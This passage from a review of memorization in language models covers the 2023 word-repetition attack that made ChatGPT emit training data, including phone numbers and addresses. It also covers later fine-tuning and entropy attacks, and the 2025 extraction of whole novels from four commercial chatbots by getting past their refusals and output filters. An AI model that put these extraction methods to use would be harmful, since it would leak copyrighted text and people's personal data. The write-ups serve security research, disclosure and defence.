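Chen and colleagues trained another version to follow a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that either permitted or forbade copying, so that the model could still quote when quotation was wanted. They randomly assigned one of the two prompts to each training pair. When the prompt permitted copying, they reversed the pair so that the model learned to prefer the original text. They started from the model that had already gone through Tulu 3, and in one version they mixed in general preference data to protect its other abilities.

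| Model and system prompt | Web pages | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, no instruction about copying | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Tulu 3, told not to copy | 16.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Switchable ParaPO, copying forbidden | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Switchable ParaPO, copying permitted | 14.4% | 8.6% | 21.0% |
| Switchable ParaPO with mixed data, copying forbidden | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
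| Switchable ParaPO with mixed data, copying permitted | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

Telling the Tulu 3 model not to copy was a poor substitute for training. The instruction hardly changed its creative writing, but reduced by more than a third how much it quoted when users explicitly asked for quotations.

The switch is strong evidence of suppression. In the version without mixed data, the model recited none of the requested passages under one system prompt and 21% under the other. Its weights were the same both times, so they must have contained the recited passages under the first prompt too. An evaluator who tested only that prompt could easily have concluded that the training had removed the text.

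This does not prove that ordinary ParaPO also leaves the memorized text in the model. Half of the switchable model's training pairs rewarded copying, which could have preserved memories that ordinary ParaPO weakens. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning an ordinary ParaPO model on unrelated text and checking whether it quotes the memorized text again.

The strongest setting, which forbade copying and mixed in no general preference data, also lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 78.2 to 53.2, and its score on a broader comparison of chat replies from 32.8 to 5.2. Mixing in that data avoided most of this damage, but the model still copied 7.6% of the web snippets.

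### Copying in ordinary use

These scores do not show how often copying occurs in practice, because few people prompt a chatbot with 200 tokens of a book. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing letters and tutorials, and searched the output for stretches of at least 50 characters that also appear on the internet. Such stretches made up as much as 15% of the output, well above the share in text that people wrote for the same tasks. However, 50 characters is only about eight to ten English words, and many of the matches are probably stock phrases.

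Copyright litigation has produced much lower figures. News publishers and authors are suing OpenAI in New York over its use of their work, and the court ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles in the sample, a rate of 0.00012%. According to the same brief, the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. In a separate brief on the authors' claims, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies of their books, or 0.00007%. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words.

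These rates are low partly because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with the articles or books in the case, and OpenAI did not count copies of anyone else's work. In an earlier letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) reports that the publishers expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain relevant output. 24 copies would amount to 2–12% of those conversations. This comparison is rough, because the publishers made their estimate before they received the sample and "relevant" may include more than copying. But it shows how a rate that is negligible across all conversations could be noticeable among those that concern the publishers' work.

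The measured rate of copying also depends on what counts as a copy. Microsoft, another defendant, searched 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant and found that 59,545 of them (0.73%) shared at least 16 words with the publishers' text, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. That is about 6,000 times OpenAI's rate for news. Some matches could be common quotations or text from web pages the assistant had just looked up.

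The publishers also dispute the sample. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deleting or replacing 10% of the chosen conversations, and asks the court to stop the company from relying on the rest. It argues that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved articles from the web. That shortage matters for the publishers' case, but much less for memorization, because text retrieved during a conversation does not come from the model's weights.

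A 10% loss is also too small to change the overall conclusion by itself. If the missing 2 million conversations had contained copies at ten times the reported rate, the total would only have roughly doubled. The publishers' allegation that OpenAI deleted billions of other conversations, including some that users had chosen not to save, is a harder problem because nobody can now check whether copying was more common in those. Hendrix (2026) reported on November 11 in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the judge had not yet taken up the central question of whether training on copyrighted work is fair use.

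Even if the rates are accurate, they are for a product with several protections, and post-training is only one of them. OpenAI's brief about the books lists four: removing duplicates from the training data, adjusting pretraining to discourage memorization, training models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtering the output. The filter compares replies with an index of passages that internal tests had found especially likely to appear. OpenAI calls its refusal training "enormously successful" in internal evaluations, but the brief gives no scores.

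Conversations from before the filter existed give some indication of how much it reduced copying. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million of them. The authors later searched 108 million conversations and, according to OpenAI, found 31 copies, or 0.00003%. The 108 million equals the original 20 million plus the 88 million, so the search probably included the unfiltered conversations. If it did, copying from these books was already rare without the filter. Refusal training, the removal of duplicates, or how seldom people ask for pages of a novel could explain why.

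Deliberate attempts to obtain the text were more successful. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 news articles and found no copies in more than 68,000 outputs. But when the expert used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3% of their content. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them to non-public models, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested. The authors' expert tested books, mostly by giving the models passages to continue. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*.

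This excerpt contains 1,899 consecutive words of the novel, which a model could not produce by chance. That length matters more as evidence of memorization than the excerpt's share of the novel, which OpenAI stresses is only 0.62%. The excerpt also shows that the rate of copying in ordinary conversations is a poor measure of what the weights contain. The models in the case range from GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, to GPT-4o mini, so these results do not describe current systems.

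### Why the first few tokens matter

Research on harmful requests suggests how a model could rarely start reciting memorized text but continue at length once started. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. Their predictions differed most over the first few tokens and were much more alike after that. When the researchers began a base model's reply with the opening words of a refusal, the model usually went on to refuse. When they began a safety-trained model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer, the model became much more likely to complete that answer.

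If safety training affects recitation in the same way, it should mainly determine whether a recitation starts and have little effect on its length. As in the earlier 50-token example, anyone who got past the opening would see the rest as often as before. Training that lowered the probability of every token would protect a long passage much better. A model that gives each token of a 1,000-token passage a probability of 0.999 outputs the whole passage in about 37% of attempts. At 0.99 per token, the rate falls to about 4 in 100,000, and supplying the first few words hardly raises it. The model would also depart from the original text after about 100 tokens on average.

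ParaPO may lower probabilities throughout a passage in this way. In creative writing, it reduced matches of 11 consecutive items much more than matches of five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to depart from memorized text after producing a long stretch of it. But five-item matches are so common in any English prose that they could hardly have fallen much.

Qi and colleagues studied harmful answers, so it is only a prediction that refusals to recite are equally shallow. Their models also continued harmful explanations they had not memorized, so the weakness is not limited to memorized text. Recitation could still be more vulnerable, because in the middle of a memorized passage a model puts almost all the probability on the next word of the original. When it composes its own answer, it has many plausible ways to continue, and some of them lead back to a refusal.

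Qi and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained models on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then change to a refusal, which extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. For copying, the equivalent would be to train a model to stop after it has begun to recite memorized text.

### Post-training data that models memorize

Post-training can also add memorized text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in OLMo 2 13B, whose post-training data is public. The researchers gave the model only the beginning of the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins. This formatting usually first appears in post-training, so it can prompt a model to reproduce text learned at that stage. They let the model continue from there and searched 939,000 instruction-tuning examples for the closest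 match to its output.

Comparing the wording, with a threshold of 90% similarity, revealed almost no memorization. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, revealed at least ten times as much. In one case the model produced a mathematics problem with the same question, answer and explanation as a training example, but with different wrong options. The similarity scores for the two texts were 0.70 for wording and 0.986 for meaning.

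Only some of these matches are memorized text in the strict sense. A model that has seen many problems built on one template could write another without having memorized any single example. The researchers also chose by hand how similar in meaning two texts had to be to count as a match. But their examples include long passages nearly identical to the training data. They also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning, which is more surprising because this training normally rewards a model's answers without teaching it to predict the questions.

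The method needs control over the chat template, which users of open-weight models have and users of commercial chatbots normally do not. The difference between the two measures also matters for other tests of copying. ParaPO teaches a model to paraphrase memorized text, and Chen and colleagues scored the result by matching words. A model could do very well on such a test while still revealing the content it had memorized. Paraphrasing may be enough for the publisher of a novel, but it does not protect the privacy of someone whose medical history the model has memorized.

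## The 2023 word-repetition attack on ChatGPT

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed while working on an unrelated project that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely if a prompt repeated the same word. Within three weeks, he and his colleagues found that some of this output matched long passages of the Pile word for word. The attack they developed is evidence about whether memorized text was suppressed or removed, because it recovered text that the model almost never produced under ordinary prompts.

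### A reassuring baseline

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) began with a method that already worked on base models. They gave a model five-token snippets from Wikipedia and let it continue each one. A chatbot tends to reply to a snippet instead of continuing it, so they asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they studied, to write out each snippet and continue from there.

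The researchers collected 50 million tokens from ChatGPT this way. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a sequence of 50 or more tokens copied from the web. This was the lowest rate of any model in the study, including one with 1.3 billion parameters. The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model, was at least 0.85%, about 40 times as high. That model follows instructions but is not built for conversation, so it is much closer to a base model than ChatGPT is.

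Either the chat model had memorized far less, or its post-training kept it from reproducing what it had memorized. These rates alone could not show which, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the two models and the researchers had to prompt them differently.

### Checking output against nine terabytes of text

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute. They merged four large public datasets (the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a 9-terabyte corpus. They then indexed every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so that a computer can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

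The researchers counted output as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the corpus exactly. To choose this threshold, they compared the corpus with news articles written after the datasets were compiled, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that length. They also excluded repetitive strings and lists of numbers, so few of the matches are likely to be coincidences.

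The result is a lower bound, because the model probably trained on many pages that the corpus lacks. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 on the web, but only 70 of these outputs were in the corpus. Exact matching also misses near-verbatim copies. The method can confirm only text that was already public, so the researchers could not have recognized a confidential document if ChatGPT had reproduced one.

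### What repetition produced

When the researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a single word forever, it typically did so several hundred times and then began to write something else. They call this divergence. Most of the new text was nonsense, but some of it came from the training data. The model emitted memorized text about 150 times as often as in the baseline test, and three times as often as the instruct model. The most effective words yielded over 100 times as much memorized text as the least effective.

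The team extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. The later conference version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same cost, or less than a cent each. The passages included paragraphs from novels, computer code, and all of Poe's "The Raven". The longest was a website's terms of service, at over 4,000 characters.

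More than 93% of the passages appeared only once, which suggests that many others had not yet been extracted. A statistical estimate put the total at no less than 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. The researchers think the true figure is closer to hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but that estimate assumes new passages would keep appearing at roughly the rate they did for a much smaller open model.

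In the 2023 paper, Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs and found memorized personal information, including phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, in 16.9% of them. The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which automated tools detected in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not indicate a decline. In both cases, the attacker could not choose whose details appeared.

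The attack extracted much less training data from other models. Nasr and colleagues tried it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Only 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent outputs were copied, and they came from 23 documents. The test cost $113, or about $5 per document. All 12 open models they tested also diverged, some of them most of the time, but almost never into memorized text. For LLaMA 65B, this happened in less than 0.14% of cases. Making a model abandon its task is therefore not enough to make it reproduce training data.

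### The same passages under ordinary prompts

The attack gave the researchers a list of passages they knew ChatGPT had memorized, which outsiders rarely have. They used this list to check the standard memorization test. They gave the chat model each of the 1,000 longest passages it had emitted, without the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it supplied the missing tokens. They then gave the same openings to the instruct model.

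| Model | Last 50 tokens exactly right | Right or nearly right (about five tokens different at most) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | 3.5% | about 7.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75% | 84% |

On the standard test, the chat model failed to reproduce more than 90% of the passages it had already produced under a different prompt. Post-training had not removed these passages from the model's weights, since the model could still produce them. An auditor using the standard test would have missed nearly all of them.

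Discoverable memorization is normally a larger category than extractable memorization, because the tester knows each passage's true opening and can prompt with it. In GPT-Neo 6B, a base model, Nasr and colleagues found that prompting with random snippets recovered only about a third of the passages already known to be discoverable. Post-training reversed this relation in ChatGPT, where prompting with the true openings recovered less than 4% of what the repetition attack had extracted.

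The instruct model's score also suggests that both models learned the text in pretraining, since they had memorized the same passages even though their post-training probably differed. The researchers note that a model can take several passes through new data to forget memorized text, and post-training is usually short compared with pretraining.

The 75% does not apply to everything the models had memorized, because the researchers chose the longest passages that the attack had produced. Some of these were boilerplate, which is common on the web and easy to memorize. These limits do not weaken the main conclusion, which requires only that the chat model had produced each passage at least once.

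It is less clear which part of post-training hid the text. In one example, the researchers asked the chat model to continue a memorized passage about the BBC that broke off just before the number of staff. The model replied that the user had not provided complete information about the number, which is a misunderstanding of the task rather than a refusal to copy. The gap between the two models may therefore come partly from training in conversation and partly from training against regurgitation. The test shows that post-training as a whole suppressed the text without removing it, but it can't isolate the effect of safety training.

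*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post about the attack, recommends testing the base model, the aligned model and the finished product. It acknowledges the objection that a base model's faults, such as writing hate speech, reveal little about the chatbot because post-training exists to change such behaviour. This objection is weaker for memorized text, since testing the base model can reveal what the weights contain. Testing the product measures how much of that text users are likely to see. Outsiders could not test the base model of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had not released it.

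Attackers also have more options than a test of one model suggests. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) points out that attackers may have access to several sizes and versions of a model and can prompt each repeatedly. In 2023 OpenAI sold access to the instruct model as well as the chat model. Someone who had the start of one of these 1,000 passages could usually have gotten the next 50 tokens from the instruct model without any special attack.

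### Why repeated words resemble the start of a document

Nasr and colleagues suspect that repeating a word works like the marker developers put between documents when they join them into one long sequence for pretraining. Text before the marker rarely helps predict what follows, so the model learns to ignore the earlier text. A chatbot given this marker might drop the conversation and begin a new document. OpenAI prevents users from entering the marker, but a long run of one word may have a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, the researchers found that as a word was repeated, part of the model's internal state came to resemble its state at the start of a text, which did not happen with ordinary text.

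Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, explained the resemblance through attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention from later positions than their content would justify. In many models the first token of a text is an attention sink, which seems to help the model write fluently. Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer marks the initial token, and one or two neurons in an early layer then give it an extremely large internal value, which causes later layers to attend to it heavily.

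The model can mistake a repeated word for the first token because of how attention computes its output. In simplified form, the output at position *i* is a weighted average:

yᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

Each v is a vector computed from one token, and the weights α add up to 1. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token's output is v₁. If the text is one word repeated many times, every v in the first layer is the same, so the output at every position is also v₁, whatever the weights are.

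A real prompt also contains other words, such as the instruction to repeat, but their influence shrinks as the number of repetitions grows. If there are 10 other tokens and every token gets equal attention, those 10 receive half of the total after 10 repetitions and 1% after 990. Yona and colleagues prove that, with more repetitions, the model's internal state at the last one approaches its state for that word alone. When they disabled the neurons responsible for the extreme values in LLaMA 2, those values fell sharply for both the first token and the repeated ones.

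A later paper, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026), supports the central part of this account. It studied five open models and forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of attention heads that focused strongly on that token rose from 0.1% to 74%. The effect appeared in all five models, though it was weaker in one. Changing the first token's positional code, which marks its place in the text, did not substantially weaken the sink in any of them. The sink seems to depend on the token's output containing no information from different tokens. Texts made of one repeated word produced consistent results in only three of the five models, so other factors must also matter.

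None of this explains why a model that has lost track of its task would recite training data. Yona and colleagues write that the mechanism by which sinks lead to leakage "remains unclear", and their main example of leakage is weak. Pythia 12B diverged into a description of 3D printing that they call a rephrasing of a web page in its training data, but the wording is different and many pages describe the same process. The open models in the earlier tests also diverged often and leaked very little. A resemblance to the start of a document might explain why ChatGPT began to write like a base model, but not why it then copied three times as often as the instruct model. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same data many times, which would increase memorization.

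Word repetition can disrupt a chatbot's instruction-following in general, as well as making it recite memorized text. In *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), Breitenbach and Wood, security researchers at Dropbox, describe placing a long run of one word between two questions. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and answered the second with the same sentence repeatedly. The consequences are more serious for memorized text, because a chatbot already explains 3D printing to anyone who asks but rarely recites a page from its training data. The experiments did not test whether divergence also leads models to give harmful explanations in their own words.

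### Patching the prompt

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on August 30, 2023, and published it 90 days later. By then the simplest version no longer worked on ChatGPT, which refused when a reporter tried it, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. A journalist at The Decoder found that a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud service still stopped repeating the word and produced other text, though the origin of that text was unknown. The version on OpenAI's own service kept repeating the word.

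The researchers' blog post compares the attack to a software exploit, a particular way of taking advantage of a flaw. A filter that rejects repeated words blocks the exploit but doesn't fix the underlying flaws, which are that the model can diverge and that it has memorized training data.

The first filter blocked only prompts that repeated a single token. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge by repeating two-token phrases instead. GPT-3.5 produced four sentences that closely matched a software manual, with 112 matching tokens in total. GPT-4 produced most of a long passage from Genesis in nearly the wording of one modern translation. This evidence is weaker than that of Nasr and colleagues, because none of the four matches in the manual reached 50 tokens and the Bible is one of the most widely copied texts on the web. OpenAI nevertheless confirmed that both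 outputs were extracted training data. Five days after receiving the report, it was also blocking repeated phrases.

Yona and colleagues tried to fix the cause of divergence inside the model. Their edit holds one of the neurons behind attention sinks at its normal value for every token after the first, so the model no longer treats repeated words like the start of a text. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points in each of three models. The edit acts on the mechanism itself, whereas a filter for exact repetition would miss other inputs that they found could also create sinks. But the edit does not remove the memorized text, and another method could still extract it, such as the fine-tuning attack that Nasr and colleagues describe in the same 2025 paper.

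### Later attacks and newer models

Later research on open models confirmed that repetition is an unreliable way to extract text. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) used 500 prompts that asked LLaMA 2 70B to repeat a word, and the model diverged in 78% of cases. They report that when memorized text did appear, it followed a sustained rise in entropy, meaning that the model had become more uncertain about the next token. However, in their comparison of attacks, repetition produced a verbatim match in only 0.2% of this model's outputs, or one in 500, so the entropy pattern may rest on very few examples.

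Ko and colleagues then designed an attack that searches for input tokens that keep the model uncertain. On three base models, 6.0% to 22.2% of outputs contained at least 50 tokens of verbatim training text, compared with 0–0.2% for word repetition. For models with safety training, they first fine-tuned the model on questions paired with answers to other questions. The table gives the share of 500 outputs that contained a match.

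| Attack | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 3 Instruct 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wikipedia snippets | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Earlier fine-tuning attack | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| New attack with fine-tuning | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| New attack with fine-tuning, up to five tokens different | 5.4% | 17.2% | 10.2% |

The zeros for repetition are weak evidence about safety training, because the same attack also recovered almost nothing from base models. The Wikipedia snippets are a better comparison. They produced verbatim matches in 8.6% of outputs from the base version of Llama 2 70B and in none from the chat version. As with ChatGPT, post-training greatly reduced copying under a simple prompt, but a stronger method still recovered some text.

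Much of that recovery came from the fine-tuning. On Llama 2-Chat, the new attack succeeded 1.2% of the time without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it succeeded 2.4% of the time even with random tokens and 3.0% with specially chosen ones, a difference of only three outputs in 500. Ko and colleagues also had full access to the weights and entered their prompts without the usual chat formatting, so their results do not apply directly to commercial chatbots.

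There is little evidence on newer commercial models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) revived the repetition attack with a technique for getting prompts past input filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash diverged, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. The researchers did not try to extract training data, partly because the low yield from Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested extraction would be too expensive. There appears to be no published test of the attack on the leading commercial models of 2026, so it is unknown whether they still diverge or what text they would produce if they did.

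## Recovering whole books from four commercial chatbots in 2025

The word-repetition attack could not target a particular text, but authors and publishers usually want to know whether a chatbot will recite a specific book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting books from production language models*. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books from four commercial systems: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

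Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from the base model of Llama 3.1 70B, and they controlled how it chose each token. The four commercial systems had been post-trained and had further safeguards, and outsiders could only send prompts and read replies. Ahmed and colleagues accessed the systems through the developer interfaces, which may not have the same safeguards as the consumer apps.

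### A short opening, then requests to continue

In the first phase, the researchers gave each system part of a book's first sentence or two and asked it to continue with the original text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known method of getting past refusals. They went on to the second phase only if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the rest of the opening in one unbroken run of words.

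In the second phase, the researchers kept asking the system to continue until it refused or indicated that the book had ended, or until they reached a limit on the number of requests. They supplied no more of the book, so all the later text had to come from the system. This makes the experiment a test of extractable memorization.

The researchers could not see the companies' training data, so they inferred from the length of the matches that the books were in it. All 13 books are in Books3, a widely circulated collection of pirated books. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training data of all four systems ended, and none could complete its opening.

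### Measuring recall across a whole book

Even a very good recitation of a novel will change a word or a comma somewhere, so a test that required an exact match over the whole book would count it as a failure. Ahmed and colleagues instead measured near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, which is the share of a book's words that appear in the output within long, closely matching passages. They calculated it in three steps:

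1. Find runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard any passage with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining passages if no more than ten words separate them, then discard any with fewer than 100 matching words.

If *m* is the number of matching words left at the end and |B| is the number of words in the book, then:

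nv-recall = *m* / |B|

Suppose a system's output for an 80,000-word novel contains one passage with 5,000 matching words, plus 50 scattered passages of 60 words each. Its nv-recall is 5,000 / 80,000, or 6.25%, because the scattered passages don't count, although each is longer than the standard memorization test requires. Repeated text counts only once, and text out of order may not count at all. The measure is therefore more likely to understate copying than to overstate it.

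### From nearly a whole novel to part of one chapter

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase.

| System | Response to the first request | nv-recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
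| Grok 3 | Complied | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even the 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. Every system in the table reproduced a passage longer than the longest one Nasr and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT in 2023, which was roughly 700 words.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% each of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The first two are still under copyright in the United States. The copies were not clean; the *Gatsby* output, for example, covered 97.5% of the novel but also repeated long stretches of it.

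Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not decline plain requests to write out a copyrighted novel, so they failed to meet even a weak standard of transfer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at first, but once the researchers had gotten past that refusal, it answered hundreds of further requests without refusing again. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and this result suggests that refusals to recite may be similarly shallow. Another possible explanation is that each new request came after pages of the novel that the system had already written, and that context alone could make it more likely to continue.

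These figures are weak evidence about books in general, because the researchers took most of the 13 from a list of books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized unusually well. Even so, most experiments recovered 10% or less. All four systems failed the first phase for the romance novel *The Duchess War*. An obscure book would probably give similar results.

The figures are also not a sound basis for ranking the four systems, because the researchers used different settings for each one, chosen to recover as much text as possible, and mostly report a single run per book. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the amount of *Harry Potter* they recovered varied widely with the settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's higher score therefore does not show that it had memorized more than the others.

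Low scores are also hard to interpret, because in most runs the output followed the book for part of the first chapter and then departed from it, and the procedure could not bring it back. A system could have memorized a later chapter perfectly and still score near zero. Percentages also don't show how much text was reproduced, since books differ in length. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which was about 3,700 words, more than GPT-4.1 produced of *Harry Potter*.

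Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results on September 9, 2025. The researchers checked again 90 days later and found that the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results don't establish how much of the books the new models would recite.

### What GPT-4.1's late refusal shows

Every GPT-4.1 run ended in a refusal, and all the text the researchers recovered from it in the main experiments came from first chapters. With *Harry Potter*, the last reply before the refusal was "That is the end of Chapter One."

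The researchers then restarted the procedure at each chapter, using that chapter's first sentence as the opening, and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes accepted a request identical to one it had refused earlier. This approach recovered more text, but the researchers had to supply more of the book. The weights therefore contained more of the novel than the 4.0% recovered before the system stopped reciting.

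The apparent task, writing out a published novel page by page, is a more likely trigger for GPT-4.1's refusals than the amount of text it had copied. The model's run on *A Game of Thrones* ended in a refusal after 15 requests, although the output contained no near-verbatim passages, so a filter that compared the output with copyrighted books would have had little to detect. The run on *Frankenstein* also ended in a refusal, although that novel has long been in the public domain and such a filter should not have blocked it. A refusal triggered by the task would fit the earlier evidence that refusal depends on how closely a request resembles the ones a model learned to refuse.

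Refusing may also be easier at the end of a chapter, because the model is no longer in the middle of a memorized sentence and could plausibly comment to the user next. This is speculative, because outsiders cannot tell whether the model or a separate safeguard produced the refusal.

When a system refuses late in a conversation, the user keeps everything it has already written, but the refusal can still prevent them from recovering a whole book in that conversation. Suppose a system has an independent 5% chance of refusing each request to continue. A run of 31 requests, the length of GPT-4.1's *Harry Potter* run, would finish without a refusal about 20% of the time. A run of 480 requests, the length of Claude's, would almost never finish without one. But if the user can repeat a refused request, getting 480 replies takes about 505 requests on average, only 5% more. To stop a persistent user,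 a company would have to track how much of a book an account had received across many conversations.

Grok 3 refused late only once. It recited *1984* until the 24th request to continue, then declined and offered to carry on the story in a way that respected the source.

GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* also shows that a model can reproduce elements of a story without reproducing its text. In both the novel and the output, a pale shape moves among the trees and a tall, gaunt figure steps out of the dark, but the sentences are different. Ahmed and colleagues noticed characters, themes and plot events from the books in output from all four systems that did not match the books' text, though they did not measure how common this was. Safeguards against copying a novel's words do not necessarily affect what a model can tell about the story. This may still matter to novelists, because copyright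 can protect more than exact wording.

### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's reply before the user receives it and blocks or cuts off text it identifies as copied. It might do this by comparing the reply with an index of passages like OpenAI's.

Google's filter interrupted some of the early experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro never refused to begin a book, but after several requests its interface sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about guardrails against reciting copyrighted material. The model had complied with the request, but a different part of the system had withheld the result. The researchers reduced these stops by changing their settings and wording. If the filter only compared finished text with an index, rewording a request would matter only if it changed the output, so the stops may depend on other signals as well.

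Many filters look for exact copies, and a model can get around them without deliberate effort by the user. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a sequence from the training data, the filter forces a different choice. This makes long exact copies impossible, but the model could make a small change, such as a different spelling or punctuation mark, and then return to the memorized passage. Small changes to the style of the prompt made such near-copies easier to obtain, and sometimes the original prompt was enough.

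We would expect this if slightly altered openings can start the same recitation, as Huang and colleagues found, because a passage with one altered word is such an opening.

### How much exact matching overlooks

Until recently, researchers could not easily measure how likely a model was to produce a near-copy of a passage. A computer can calculate the probability of the exact passage in one step, but the probability of a near-copy combines those of every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in two tokens or fewer. Random sampling also takes a lot of computation, because reliably estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 requires about 100,000 samples.

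In their 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues solved this with decoding-constrained beam search. The algorithm builds many versions of the continuation one token at a time, keeping only the 20 most probable at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of the final versions that differ from the original by at most five inserted, deleted or substituted tokens. The sum is a lower bound because the algorithm may have dropped some versions that would have qualified. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

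The method works because likely variants must mostly use the model's first choices. Any token that is not the first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten such tokens bring a passage's probability below 1 in 1,000. A variant with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 must therefore use the first choice in at least 41 of 50 positions, and the search concentrates on these variants. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the lower bound was 89% of the risk the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples.

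They applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The table shows how the share of sequences counted as extractable varies with the test.

| How the test treats the model's output | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the output from greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Counts a combined probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

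The standard test (upper left) finds less than a quarter of the sequences found in the lower right. The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia articles written after the model's training data ended, so the extra matches are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

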